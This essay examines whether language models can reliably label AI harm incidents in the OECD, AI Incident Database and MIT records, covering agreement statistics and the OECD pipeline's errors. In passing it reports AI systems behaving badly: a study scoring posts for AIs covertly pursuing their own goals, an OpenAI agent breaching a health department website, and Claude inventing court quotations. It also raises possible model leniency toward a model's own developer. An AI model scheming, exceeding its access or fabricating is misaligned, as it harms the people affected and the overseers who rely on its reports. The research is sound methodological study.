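# Can language models reliably code the harms caused by language models?

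## What it means to code a harm, and why models now do it

In the social sciences, coding means reading material such as interviews or news reports and assigning it to categories or scores by a set of written rules, called a codebook. Researchers do this so that they can count and chart what the material contains. Several organisations now code reports of harm involving artificial intelligence and publish the results. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, do a growing share of this labelling. Some of the harms they label involve language models too, including models from the same developer as the model doing the labelling.

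A poisoning case from 2024 illustrates what coding a harm involves. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department and said that a neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors put him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he had bought online after consulting ChatGPT. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay. Eichenberger and colleagues (2025) reported the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* but never saw the chat log. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its response included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no health warning.

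The case is now in a public record, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1166*. Whoever codes it, human or model, has to answer roughly these questions:

- Is it an AI incident at all? The harm is certain. The link to ChatGPT rests on the patient's own account.
- What kind of harm is it? Bromide poisoning is physical and psychosis is psychological. A coder who thinks about the mechanism and not the injury might choose misinformation, and the machine-assigned label on the database page is in fact "False or misleading information".
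- How severe was it? Three weeks in hospital with psychosis is bad. A good recovery pulls the score the other way.
- Did anyone intend it? The man swapped the salt on purpose, but nobody wanted the poisoning. The machine label is "Unintentional".
- Who or what caused it? The machine label is "AI". Other candidates are OpenAI, which released the chatbot, and the man himself, who had studied nutrition in college and was running what the doctors called a personal experiment. When Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* put the case to OpenAI, a spokesperson pointed to the terms of use, which tell users not to rely on the output as their only source of truth.

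The human editor's part of the same entry, by contrast, includes qualifications that the label fields have no room for. The editor wrote that ChatGPT "reportedly" suggested the swap, and explained in a note that the recorded date, 5 August 2025, is when the case report came out, while the hospital stay was in 2024. Someone who plots incidents by date will therefore put this harm in the wrong year. Strictly, the "AI" label records only which entity the reports *present* as the main cause. The label is defensible in that sense, but a reader who sees it in a bar chart will probably take it for a finding about what did cause the harm.

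### Texts, events and hazards

Coding a harmful event is different from spotting a harmful text. A content filter decides whether a message breaks a rule. But the advice to swap chloride for bromide is harmless in a conversation about cleaning, which is where the doctors thought it probably belonged. It did damage because someone ate the bromide. A chatbot can also produce something vile that nobody acts on. To code an event, a coder needs facts from outside the text, such as blood tests, a timeline, what the person did next and what they would have done anyway. In the bromide case, the text itself is missing. So a model that is very good at flagging dangerous messages may still code events poorly.

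The most widely cited definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's monitor recorded a hazard when Meta launched an agent that could make purchases for its users, because commentators worried about privacy but no harm had yet occurred.

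Other bodies define incidents differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the database counts near misses as incidents, including self-driving Uber cars running red lights. Under the OECD's wording, those cases would fit better as hazards. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) requires a *direct* link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour, while the OECD accepts an indirect one. The bromide case easily meets the OECD's requirement, but it would take some argument to show that it meets CSET's. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. A coder can therefore follow one codebook perfectly and still contradict another database's record of the same case.

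### Three public records

Sean McGregor began work on what became the AI Incident Database in late 2018. He modeled it on aviation, where investigators archive accidents so that others can avoid repeating them. People submit reports, mostly press stories, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or falls outside the scope. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), one of those editors, counts 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618, compared with 108 in the three months to the end of January. Atherton warns against reading a trend into the increase. The summer batch contains a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local press there.

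Human editors can't settle the hard questions either. Paeth and colleagues describe incidents with no clear beginning or end, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families over a long period. They also point out that saying an AI system caused a harm means the harm would not have happened without it, and that this is often impossible to know, even for a company with full access to its own logs. They advise recording the uncertainty. One coding scheme that researchers have applied to the database does this by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

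CSET's taxonomy, the best-known set of harm categories, separates tangible harm, which an observer can verify (an injury, a financial loss), from intangible harm, which has no observable material effect (a privacy violation, unequal treatment). According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators coded each incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and a random selection went through a further quality check. Better definitions and worked examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement partly to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents this way between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

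The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* draws on a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. OpenAI models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events daily into incidents, hazards and everything else. By mid-September 2026, the monitor listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards, each with a summary, labels and a short justification, all marked as AI-generated.

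MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to code them again by type of risk, cause, severity and legal risk level. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the first version, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and stored a written reason for every label. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, but nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study, and users should treat trends as indicative. Its severity scale began with ten categories adapted from CSET and now has thirteen (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker*). One of the additions is psychological harm, and the original ten had no separate category for the bromide patient's psychosis.

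Human and machine records have also become harder to separate. People still choose and describe the incidents in the AI Incident Database, but the only taxonomy on the bromide entry is MIT's, which appears under the heading "Machine-Classified".

### Why models took over the labelling

The usual reason given for using models to code harms is the volume of reports. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) calls human review "increasingly impractical" as reports multiply. This is plainly true of the OECD's monitor, since no plausible team of annotators could read a thousand news events a day. The monitor relied on older machine-learning methods even before it adopted language models in November 2024.

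The case is less obvious for the AI Incident Database. CSET's annotators coded about 12 incidents a month while still developing their taxonomy, and the database took in roughly four times as many, about 49 a month, in the summer of 2026. That is a lot for a small team, but a funded one could handle it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents by hand. Two of them trained together on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently, and met at intervals to settle every disagreement. The team left the OECD's monitor out of its sample, partly because the monitor's curation is automatic.

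Hand coding is hard to redo under new rules. Li and colleagues had to invent rules as they went. Where a report didn't establish whether anyone had come to harm, they coded the worst case. When a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, for example, they assumed the decision was wrong and the user suffered for it. Another team might reasonably choose the opposite rule, and then someone would have to read all 499 cases again. Mylius gives this as a second reason to use models, which can apply a new taxonomy to the whole archive, including cases that earlier teams coded under incompatible schemes. Given the database's size, this seems the stronger of the two reasons.

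### What "reliably" can mean

Coding harms reliably can mean any of three things, and a model can do well on one while failing another.

Reliability may mean that the model gives the same answer when it codes the same case again. This is self-consistency, and in MIT's 2026 pilot it ranged from 69% to 94% depending on the model. Similar variation appears in the OECD's monitor when many newspapers cover one event. In November 2025 OpenAI answered a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide after long use of ChatGPT, and denied that its product was to blame. In OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), most of the articles about that filing are labelled "incident", often with the justification that ChatGPT "directly" led to the death. A Jiji Press story on the same filing was labelled "complementary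 information", on the grounds that causation was in dispute. This isn't a clean repeat test, because the articles differ in wording, but the underlying facts were the same. Consistency alone also doesn't show that the coding is correct, since a coder that marked every case "AI, unintentional" would score 100%.

Or they may mean that the model agrees with human experts. Most validation studies measure this, and it is a better test, but the experts don't fully agree with each other, which limits how accurate a model can be by this standard.

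In the remaining sense, a model codes reliably if its mistakes don't favour anyone. Agreement scores can hide such a bias completely. Imagine a record of 100 cases, 50 for each of two developers, in which experts rate 20 of each developer's cases as severe. A model that mislabels any ten cases agrees with the experts 90% of the time. If the mistakes run in both directions and affect both developers equally, the totals barely change. But if all ten are the first developer's severe cases marked as mild, the published record shows 10 severe cases for that developer and 20 for the other, so the first looks twice as safe.

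This last kind of error matters most when models code harms that models caused, because the coder is then connected to one of the parties. The OECD's monitor uses OpenAI's models to code deaths that families blame on ChatGPT. MIT's tracker has used Anthropic's Claude on a database that includes an incident in which Claude reportedly invented quotations for a court filing. Leniency here means coding a harm as milder, less intended or less attributable because of who caused it. It doesn't average out as a record grows, as random mistakes tend to, and comparing records may not expose it if most of them rely on models from the same few companies.

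None of this shows that models are lenient toward their own developers. In the Raine entries, the codes from OpenAI's models mostly went against OpenAI, and some of the justifications treated the family's allegations as established fact. This is evidence against a blanket exemption for a model's own developer, but a smaller bias is still possible, and detecting it would require comparable cases involving another developer's chatbot. MIT's pilot found that errors on one of its scales were fairly balanced, with 43% too high and 57% too low, but it did not break them down by whose system had caused the harm.

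A bias in the coding would affect some later work, because people use these records to make comparisons and set priorities. The OECD built its monitor for policymakers, and *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, describes wide use among policy and research communities. *Time* magazine and the 2026 *World Disasters Report* have both drawn on MIT's tracker. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), by the AI Incident Database's founder, notes that *The Guardian* relied on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. It adds that the OECD's reporting framework, which builds partly on the database, has contributed to work at two international standards bodies.

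There is also little else to check the records against. The companies that run the systems know the most about what went wrong, but McGregor argues that they have a legal reason not to write it down, because a plaintiff's lawyer would ask a court to make them hand over any candid internal account of a harm.

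## How agreement with human experts is measured

Researchers have little to check an incident record against, so they usually test a model coder by comparing its labels with those of human experts. The result depends heavily on which statistic they choose and on whether the model and the experts are given the same test, which they aren't in several published comparisons.

### Exact match, kappa and weighted kappa

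Suppose two coders each rate the same 20 incidents as mild, moderate or severe:

| | B: mild | B: moderate | B: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: mild** | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| **A: moderate** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| **A: severe** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

The coders chose the same label in the 14 cases on the diagonal, so their exact match is 14/20, or 70%. Some of those matches are luck, though. Each coder calls half the incidents mild, so two people handing out labels at random in these proportions would both say "mild" 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. They would both say "moderate" 9% of the time and "severe" 4%, which makes 38% in all. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to full agreement that the coders covered:

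kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But kappa makes no distinction between a near miss and a wild one. For ordered scales like severity, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which squares the distance between the two scores:

QWK = 1 − (observed mean squared distance) / (mean squared distance under chance)

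With the levels numbered 1 to 3, all six disagreements in the table are one step apart, so the observed weighted disagreement is 6/20 = 0.30. By chance, 42% of pairs would be one step apart and 20% would be two steps apart. Two-step disagreements count four times as much, so the expected weighted disagreement is 0.42 + 4 × 0.20 = 1.22, and QWK is 1 − 0.30/1.22 = 0.75. If two of the six disagreements had been between mild and severe, with the same row and column totals, exact match and kappa would not have changed, but QWK would have dropped to 0.51.

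Exact match is least informative when one label dominates, as "not severe" does in most collections of incidents. Suppose coder A marks three of 100 incidents as severe and coder B marks four, with only one incident in common. They agree on 95 of the 100 incidents, but on only one of the six that at least one of them marked as severe, and their kappa is 0.26. A coder that never used the label "severe" would match coder A on 97 incidents, with a kappa of zero. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a real case in which three models labelling the same answers had high percentage agreement but low kappa on one category, because the labels were so lopsided.

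Researchers often describe agreement scores in words. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the usual scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Agreement up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". The boundaries are conventions and don't follow from the mathematics. The same paper treats 0.67 as the usual minimum for drawing research conclusions, whereas *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* puts strong agreement at 0.60, so a kappa of 0.65 meets one threshold but not the other. The label also depends on the statistic used. Agreement on the 20 incidents in the table is "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by QWK.

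### Does the model match the human baseline?

Experts disagree with each other, so a model can't fairly be expected to agree with them perfectly. A more reasonable standard is the human baseline, which is how closely two experts agree before they discuss the cases. Teams that build coding pipelines often report that a model meets or exceeds this baseline. However, many of them compare the two experts with each other but compare the model with a consensus label that combines both experts' judgments. Any competent coder will agree more closely with the consensus than with either expert, because the experts' errors partly cancel out.

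In *Scheming in the wild*, for example, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used models to score posts on X for evidence that an AI system had covertly pursued a goal of its own. Their two experts agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' averaged scores at 0.77, which they describe as exceeding human-human agreement. Neither this study nor the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot, which used a similar comparison, estimates how well a third expert would have agreed with the same average. The following estimate is a new calculation.

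Treat each expert's score as a true score plus random error, and scale the scores so that each expert's have a variance of 1. If the experts also have the same average score, their QWK is simply the correlation between them, r. Now average the first two experts. Some of their error cancels, and the variance of the average is (1 + r)/2. The third expert's covariance with that average is still r. When two sets of scores have equal means, QWK is twice their covariance divided by the sum of their variances, so the third expert's expected score is:

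QWK = 2r / (1 + (1 + r)/2) = 4r / (3 + r)

For r = 0.70, this gives 0.76, so Claude's 0.77 is about what another expert of the same quality would have achieved, which is good but not superhuman. A model that scored 0.70 against the experts' average would seem to match them but would be a noisier coder than either. For the severity scale in MIT's pilot, where the two reviewers' agreement was only 0.31, the fair target is about 0.37.

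The formula assumes that the three experts are equally good, that their errors are independent, that they use the scale in the same way and that the consensus is a plain average, but real cases depart from these assumptions. Experts with the same training probably share some errors, in which case a third expert from a different background would score lower than the formula predicts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' experts discussed any post on which they differed by more than two points, and MIT's reviewers settled every disagreement by discussion. Discussion could make the consensus more accurate than an average, or it could pull the consensus toward the more confident expert's opinion.

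The same gap appears with yes-or-no labels. Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time, independently, and that two experts who discuss a case always reach the right answer if at least one of them already had it. The two will agree with each other before discussion in 82% of cases, but a third expert will agree with their consensus in 89%. A model that agrees with the consensus in 82% of cases would therefore match the agreement between two experts and still make noticeably more mistakes than either of them.

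A cleaner design treats the model as one more rater and compares it with each person separately. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests model responses for undesirable behaviour, did this with six annotators and 90 items. The model judge agreed with individual annotators slightly less (kappa 0.71) than they agreed with each other (0.76). These figures can be compared directly because both measure agreement between two individual raters.

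Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) applied the design to incident records in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Their model decides whether an incident fits a precise question, such as how many injuries autonomous vehicles caused. On that topic its average kappa with human raters was 0.69, compared with 0.56 between the humans. On chatbots and self-harm it was 0.81, compared with 0.68. Under this design, a higher score for the model suggests that it is closer to the raters' shared reading than a typical rater is. But the overall decision combines two judgements. On one of them, whether the specified harm had occurred, the model's kappa in the vehicle cases was only 0.51, compared with 0.80 between the humans. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check with negligible statistical power. They would want at least five raters per topic, a second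 model and a second run.

Even a fair average can make a model look better than it is if the sample contains many disputed cases. When two people disagree, adding a third label at random can't lower the measured agreement, because the label either matches one of theirs or differs from both. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed this effect on a task in which five people judged whether one sentence followed from another. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for any number of coders. Alpha was 0.70 among the people, and 0.72 between their majority label and the majority label from a 2024 Claude model. On the most disputed items, it was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 between the majority labels, compared with 1.00 and 0.83 on the unanimous items.

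Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the model's resemblance to the human majority was largely an illusion. This is a little harsh, because people selected for agreeing with each other will always score 1.00, and a sixth person would probably have missed a few of those items too. Still, the model gave a different answer on 11% of the unanimous items, which the overall score did not show. A more recent test, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), also had five annotators per item. Its model judge was right on 93% of yes-or-no labels when all five agreed and on about 76% when only two did.

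### What 10 or 52 cases can show

MIT's pilot used ten incidents, and *Scheming in the wild* used 52 posts. If a model matches the experts on eight incidents out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 49% to 94%. With 42 matches out of 52, it runs from 68% to 89%. Estimates of QWK are no more precise. If the experts' 0.70 behaves like an ordinary correlation, its interval with 52 posts runs from about 0.53 to 0.82, which includes Claude's 0.77. MIT's pilot has a hundred severity ratings, but they cover ten harm types in the same ten incidents, so they are much less informative than ratings of a hundred separate incidents.

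Testing a model on ten cases can reveal a gross failure but can't rule out occasional serious mistakes. In the pilot, four of eight models scored worse than chance at assigning legal risk levels. But an error that affects one incident in 20 has a 60% chance of not appearing among ten cases, and a 7% chance of not appearing among 52.

Measured agreement also depends on which cases researchers choose. Shaffer Shane and colleagues deliberately included posts that showed each behaviour of interest and posts that showed none. This is a sensible way to test the whole scale, but a wide spread of cases also raises QWK. Under the same simple model of true score plus error, halving the variance of the true scores would lower the experts' agreement from 0.70 to 0.54, even if they coded just as carefully. Agreement on a varied test set may therefore overstate agreement on a typical sample of posts.

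Agreement can also be misleading when researchers test a prompt on the same cases they used to improve it. After the poor results on legal risk levels, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, focusing on ratings that differed from the human consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each clarification separately, then all five together, on the same ten incidents. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every scale. But clarifications written to fix mistakes on these incidents will tend to improve the ratings for them, whether or not they help with new cases.

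Choosing the prompt with the highest score inflates measured agreement further. If six prompts are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the best of them will average about 87% on a ten-case test by luck. Prompts for a single model share many errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it always raises the score. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' 0.77 has the same weakness, because they compared nine models and reported the best one's score on the same posts they used to choose it. Measuring the final version on cases that were not used for tuning avoids this. The MIT team says it will hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents for this.

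### The alternative annotator test

A high kappa doesn't tell a research team whether to use the model. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that addresses the decision directly, by checking whether the model would be a reasonable substitute for recruiting another person. It works like this:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of cases.
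2. The researchers set one person aside. For each case they check who agrees better with the remaining people, the model or the person they removed. A tie counts for both.
3. They test whether the model does at least as well as that person, after giving it an allowance because it is cheaper.
4. They repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

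The model and the excluded person are each compared with the same remaining coders, so their levels of agreement can be compared directly. Calderon and colleagues set a minimum of 30 cases and find that 50 to 100 are usually enough. They advise against using only two people, because the test then shows only which of the two the model resembles more. MIT's pilot and *Scheming in the wild* had two experts each, so neither could have run the test as recommended.

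A model can pass the test without being as good as a person. The suggested allowance is 0.2 when the humans are experts, so a model can pass even if its rate of doing at least as well is almost 20 percentage points below the expert's. Rare labels are a problem for this test too. In one dataset of summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always gave the top score would pass just by tying with the humans. They fix this by giving more weight to cases with uncommon labels, which anyone testing a model on severe harms would need to do.

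Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version of the test that doesn't require the same people to label every case. It draws three human labels per case, replaces one with the model's, and checks that agreement among the three doesn't fall by more than a small margin. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and with the default prompt 71 of 201 combinations passed. The task mattered more than the model, since every model passed at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passed at judging persuasiveness. So a model that passes at sorting incidents by type of harm would still need separate tests for severity and intent.

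Some evidence suggests that the newer test picks out accurate models. It was tried on a set of images whose correct labels were independently known. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Incident records have no independently known correct labels, and Omar and colleagues note that their test can't detect errors the model shares with the humans. So no agreement score can rule out that a model is lenient towards a developer if the experts are lenient too.

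### When experts disagree

The calculations so far treat disagreement between experts as noise around a right answer, and some of it is, as when a coder misreads a date or skips a paragraph. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) argues that much of it has another source. Nakamura, Tan and Yean independently coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and 13 models applied the same codebooks. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The models disagreed most, both with the humans and with each other, on the texts the humans had disagreed on. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among the humans, among the models, and between the two groups. This pattern is hard to explain by carelessness, because careless coders would make mistakes on different texts.

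Nakamura and colleagues also say researchers shouldn't presume the human label is right when a model's label differs. This is a fair default for ambiguous texts, but the argument is weaker for coding harms, where a person and a model may both too readily accept a newspaper's account of who was to blame. Elangovan and colleagues add that agreement statistics suit random human errors, whereas machine errors tend to be systematic, so a model that misreads one kind of case will keep misreading it.

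Experts coding the bromide poisoning could disagree in two ways. They could give different severity scores because one scores the psychosis and the other the recovery, which a better codebook could resolve by specifying which moment to score. They could also disagree about how to divide responsibility between the chatbot and the man, even if both are careful and have the same facts. A codebook could not resolve this as easily, since a rule that forced them to agree would raise kappa by imposing one view of who was responsible.

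When experts apply different standards, a consensus label can mislead. If one expert scores a developer's responsibility as 2 and another as 6, the average of 4 matches neither expert's view. The third-rater formula also no longer applies, because it assumes that errors cancel around a true score, and here there isn't one. Different standards and random error can produce the same kappa, so kappa alone isn't enough to distinguish them. A simple check is to have each expert code the same cases again some weeks later. Experts who repeat their own labels but still differ from each other are probably applying different standards.

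*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, recommends comparing models with a range of human perspectives instead of a single reference set. Which human judgements a model is compared with can change the result. Calderon and colleagues point out that in hate speech, often one annotator from an underrepresented group recognises the offence, and a majority vote discards that judgement. Omar and colleagues found that four models passed their test on chatbot safety ratings when compared with all the annotators together, but only one passed in every group when they ran the test separately within 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

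## How a report becomes a counted incident

Agreement scores measure how well a model labels cases that someone has already selected. Building a record of incidents first requires deciding whether a news story describes a harm and whether that harm is already in the record. Language models make both decisions in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the published method includes no step where a person checks an entry.

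### The OECD's pipeline

According to the OECD's methodology page, a story becomes an entry in five steps:

1. Event Registry, the commercial news service that supplies the articles, groups stories about the same happening into a cluster, or "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars.
2. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem to have nothing to do with incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
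3. The models then classify every article in the event from its text, and the event takes the most common label. If an event starts out as an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, it becomes a hazard.
4. A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's rank in its own country. It writes the title and summary and fills in the harm type, severity, country and other fields.
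5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

The methodology page puts the number of entries this produces at about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The second figure seems to be right, because the OECD listed about 18,935 entries on 12 November 2026 and about 19,533 twenty days later, an increase of about 30 a day.

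About 1,000 events come in each day and the models reject roughly 97% of them, so small error rates matter a lot. If the models wrongly let through 1% of the unrelated events, that would add about ten false entries a day, a third of the monitor's growth. Relevant events that are wrongly rejected leave no public trace, because an event that GPT-4o mini discards never reaches the larger model or the website. To measure these errors, someone would have to read a sample of the discarded events.

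The vote in step 3 probably helps less than it seems. If the models label each article correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three articles will be right about 90% of the time. But newspapers often print the same agency story, and three copies of one text will tend to get the same label, right or wrong. When they do, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

Timing limits step 4. The pipeline processes events when they are one to four days old, and o3-mini writes the summary and labels when the entry is added. If an injured person dies two weeks later, or a court rejects the story a year later, the published method has no step for updating the labels.

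The steps can also contradict each other. In November 2026 the OECD added an entry about a warning from the police commissioner of Hyderabad. According to the summary, hackers were using AI agents, "resulting in significant financial fraud". The justification for the "hazard" label was that no actual harm had occurred yet. Both texts are marked "AI generated". A reader who filters the monitor for incidents won't find this entry, although its summary describes one.

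### Categories missing from the published method

The OECD's methodology page had the same text in December 2026 as in September 2025, including the names of the three models. At least part of it is out of date, because it describes three categories and the justifications on recent entries use two more, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". Judging by their use there, "Complementary Information" covers updates on past events and responses to them, and "Beneficial Use" covers AI that only helps to prevent harm from other sources.

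The monitor was already using the category "complementary information" in November 2025, when it applied it to one of the articles about the Raine lawsuit. The working codebook therefore has at least five categories, and the definitions of two aren't public. OpenAI's models may also have changed, but an outsider can't tell. Nobody outside the OECD can rerun the classification to check whether it gives the same results.

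Follow-up stories sometimes enter the count despite the extra categories meant to keep them out. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website. When Australia's prime minister announced a new AI regulator in response, the OECD added an entry dated 10 November and classified it as an incident. According to the model's justification, the regulatory plans were complementary information, but "incident" took priority because the breach itself had caused harm. By that reasoning, almost any news about the aftermath of a harm could become an incident with a new date.

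### Matching incidents to a precise question

Mengesha and colleagues built an assessor that checks whether an already recorded incident fits one specific question, rather than whether a story describes any kind of AI incident. The question has four parts: who or what is at risk (the subject), what exposes them to the harm (the opportunity), the harm to be counted (the risk event) and the time period. One of their questions is how many US residents exposed to deepfake investment scams lose money per year.

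A model, by default Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, then processes the database one incident at a time. It is normally given only the title, the description and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties, not the underlying news reports. It labels whether the subject fits and whether the risk event fits, each as "true", "false" or "indeterminate". It also estimates the lowest and highest number of harms in the incident. An incident with two "true" labels is a full match, and the software adds up the estimates for all full matches in each period.

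This model agreed with human raters on full matches better than they agreed with each other, both for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and for chatbots and self-harm. It did less well on some parts of the match. In the vehicle cases, it was clearly worse than the humans at judging whether the risk event had occurred. In the chatbot cases, its kappa on whether the subject fitted was 0.41, compared with 0.51 among the humans.

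A model can be weak at coding individual parts and still be good at judging whether an incident is a full match. This may be because each part has three possible answers, while a full match is yes or no. The prompt tells the model to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. If a person answers "false" and the model answers "indeterminate", they disagree about the part but agree that the incident isn't a full match.

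These results are weak evidence because the vehicle cases had only three raters and the chatbot cases only four. In one pairing, the model and a human rater agreed perfectly, which Mengesha and colleagues suspect may mean that labels leaked during the rating. The raters also estimated the number of harms in each incident, but the published kappas cover only the matching, which is a serious gap because the worst failures were in the counts.

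### When a statistic counts as an event

The self-harm question is how many conversations a year involve a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encourages or fails to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, the assessor found two full matches for 2024 and counted two harms. For 2025, it found 12 full matches and counted between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

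Mengesha and colleagues then read the 12 matches from 2025. Six were about individual people. Three were safety tests in which chatbots had given dangerous answers. The other three were composite narratives, meaning reports about a pattern or statistic that the database had recorded as events. The first was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. The second was an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The third was an assessment of chatbot personas, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide.

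The last two account for almost the whole count, but neither measures the harm in question. One is a count of users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, who may have received good answers, and the other is a count of personas rather than conversations. The model correctly recognised that the entries were about chatbots and suicide, but it took numbers from them that measured something else.

Other questions produced the same kind of result, as these counts from the AI Incident Database show:

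| Question | Earlier period: matches | Earlier period: harms | Later period: matches | Later period: harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm (2024, 2025) | 2 | 2 | 12 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Deepfake investment scams (2024, 2025) | 13 | 13–1,101 | 21 | 23–970,166 |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors (2022, 2024) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 15–71 |

For wrongful arrests, the number of matching incidents stayed the same while the count of harms at least doubled. The American Civil Liberties Union, which compiles such cases from lawsuits and the press, had documented two in each of those years. For deepfake scams, the upper bound for 2025 is about 42,000 times the lower bound, so the range is too wide to be useful.

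Mengesha and colleagues use these counts only as a minimum for the true figure. Their separate estimate for the self-harm question runs into the millions of conversations, so even 110,025 could be too low. The counts aren't evidence of a trend, though, because the increase from two harms to more than 10,000 depends on which year a company happened to publish a statistic. The assessor's own rules also bar a verdict when either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two.

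Human editors also contributed to this problem by admitting the composite narratives to the AI Incident Database, where an entry sometimes covers a cluster of related events. A reader can see that such an entry covers more than one case, but a program that adds up numbers can't detect this unless someone programs it to check.

Composite narratives are more common in the OECD's monitor. On 9 November 2026 the OECD recorded a survey finding as an incident. The survey found that employers had asked 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI to come back. Three weeks later the OECD did the same with United Nations reports on sex trafficking, which showed a 78% rise in identified child victims between 2019 and 2024. The people in both cases may have been harmed, but neither entry records an event with a date, a place and a victim.

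The definition is partly to blame. The OECD defines an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events", and a model could reasonably classify five years of trafficking as a series of events. The hazard category is vaguer still, because almost any warning describes something that could plausibly happen. Recent hazards include a forecast that AI will cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. The codebook would need a rule on whether patterns and forecasts count, and perhaps a separate category for them, because a more accurate model would not resolve the ambiguity.

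### Duplicates and wrong merges

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD's monitor for incidents involving chatbots and self-harm. A model found eight full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After people removed composite narratives and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw matches rose almost tenfold and the remaining cases threefold, but an increase from one case to three is little evidence of a trend.

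The AI Incident Database had about a tenth as many entries as the OECD monitor at the time, yet it yielded six individual cases for 2025. The comparison is inexact because the six include suicidal thoughts, and Mengesha and colleagues had limited the OECD search to certain US entries. Still, the monitor clearly didn't hold ten times as many cases.

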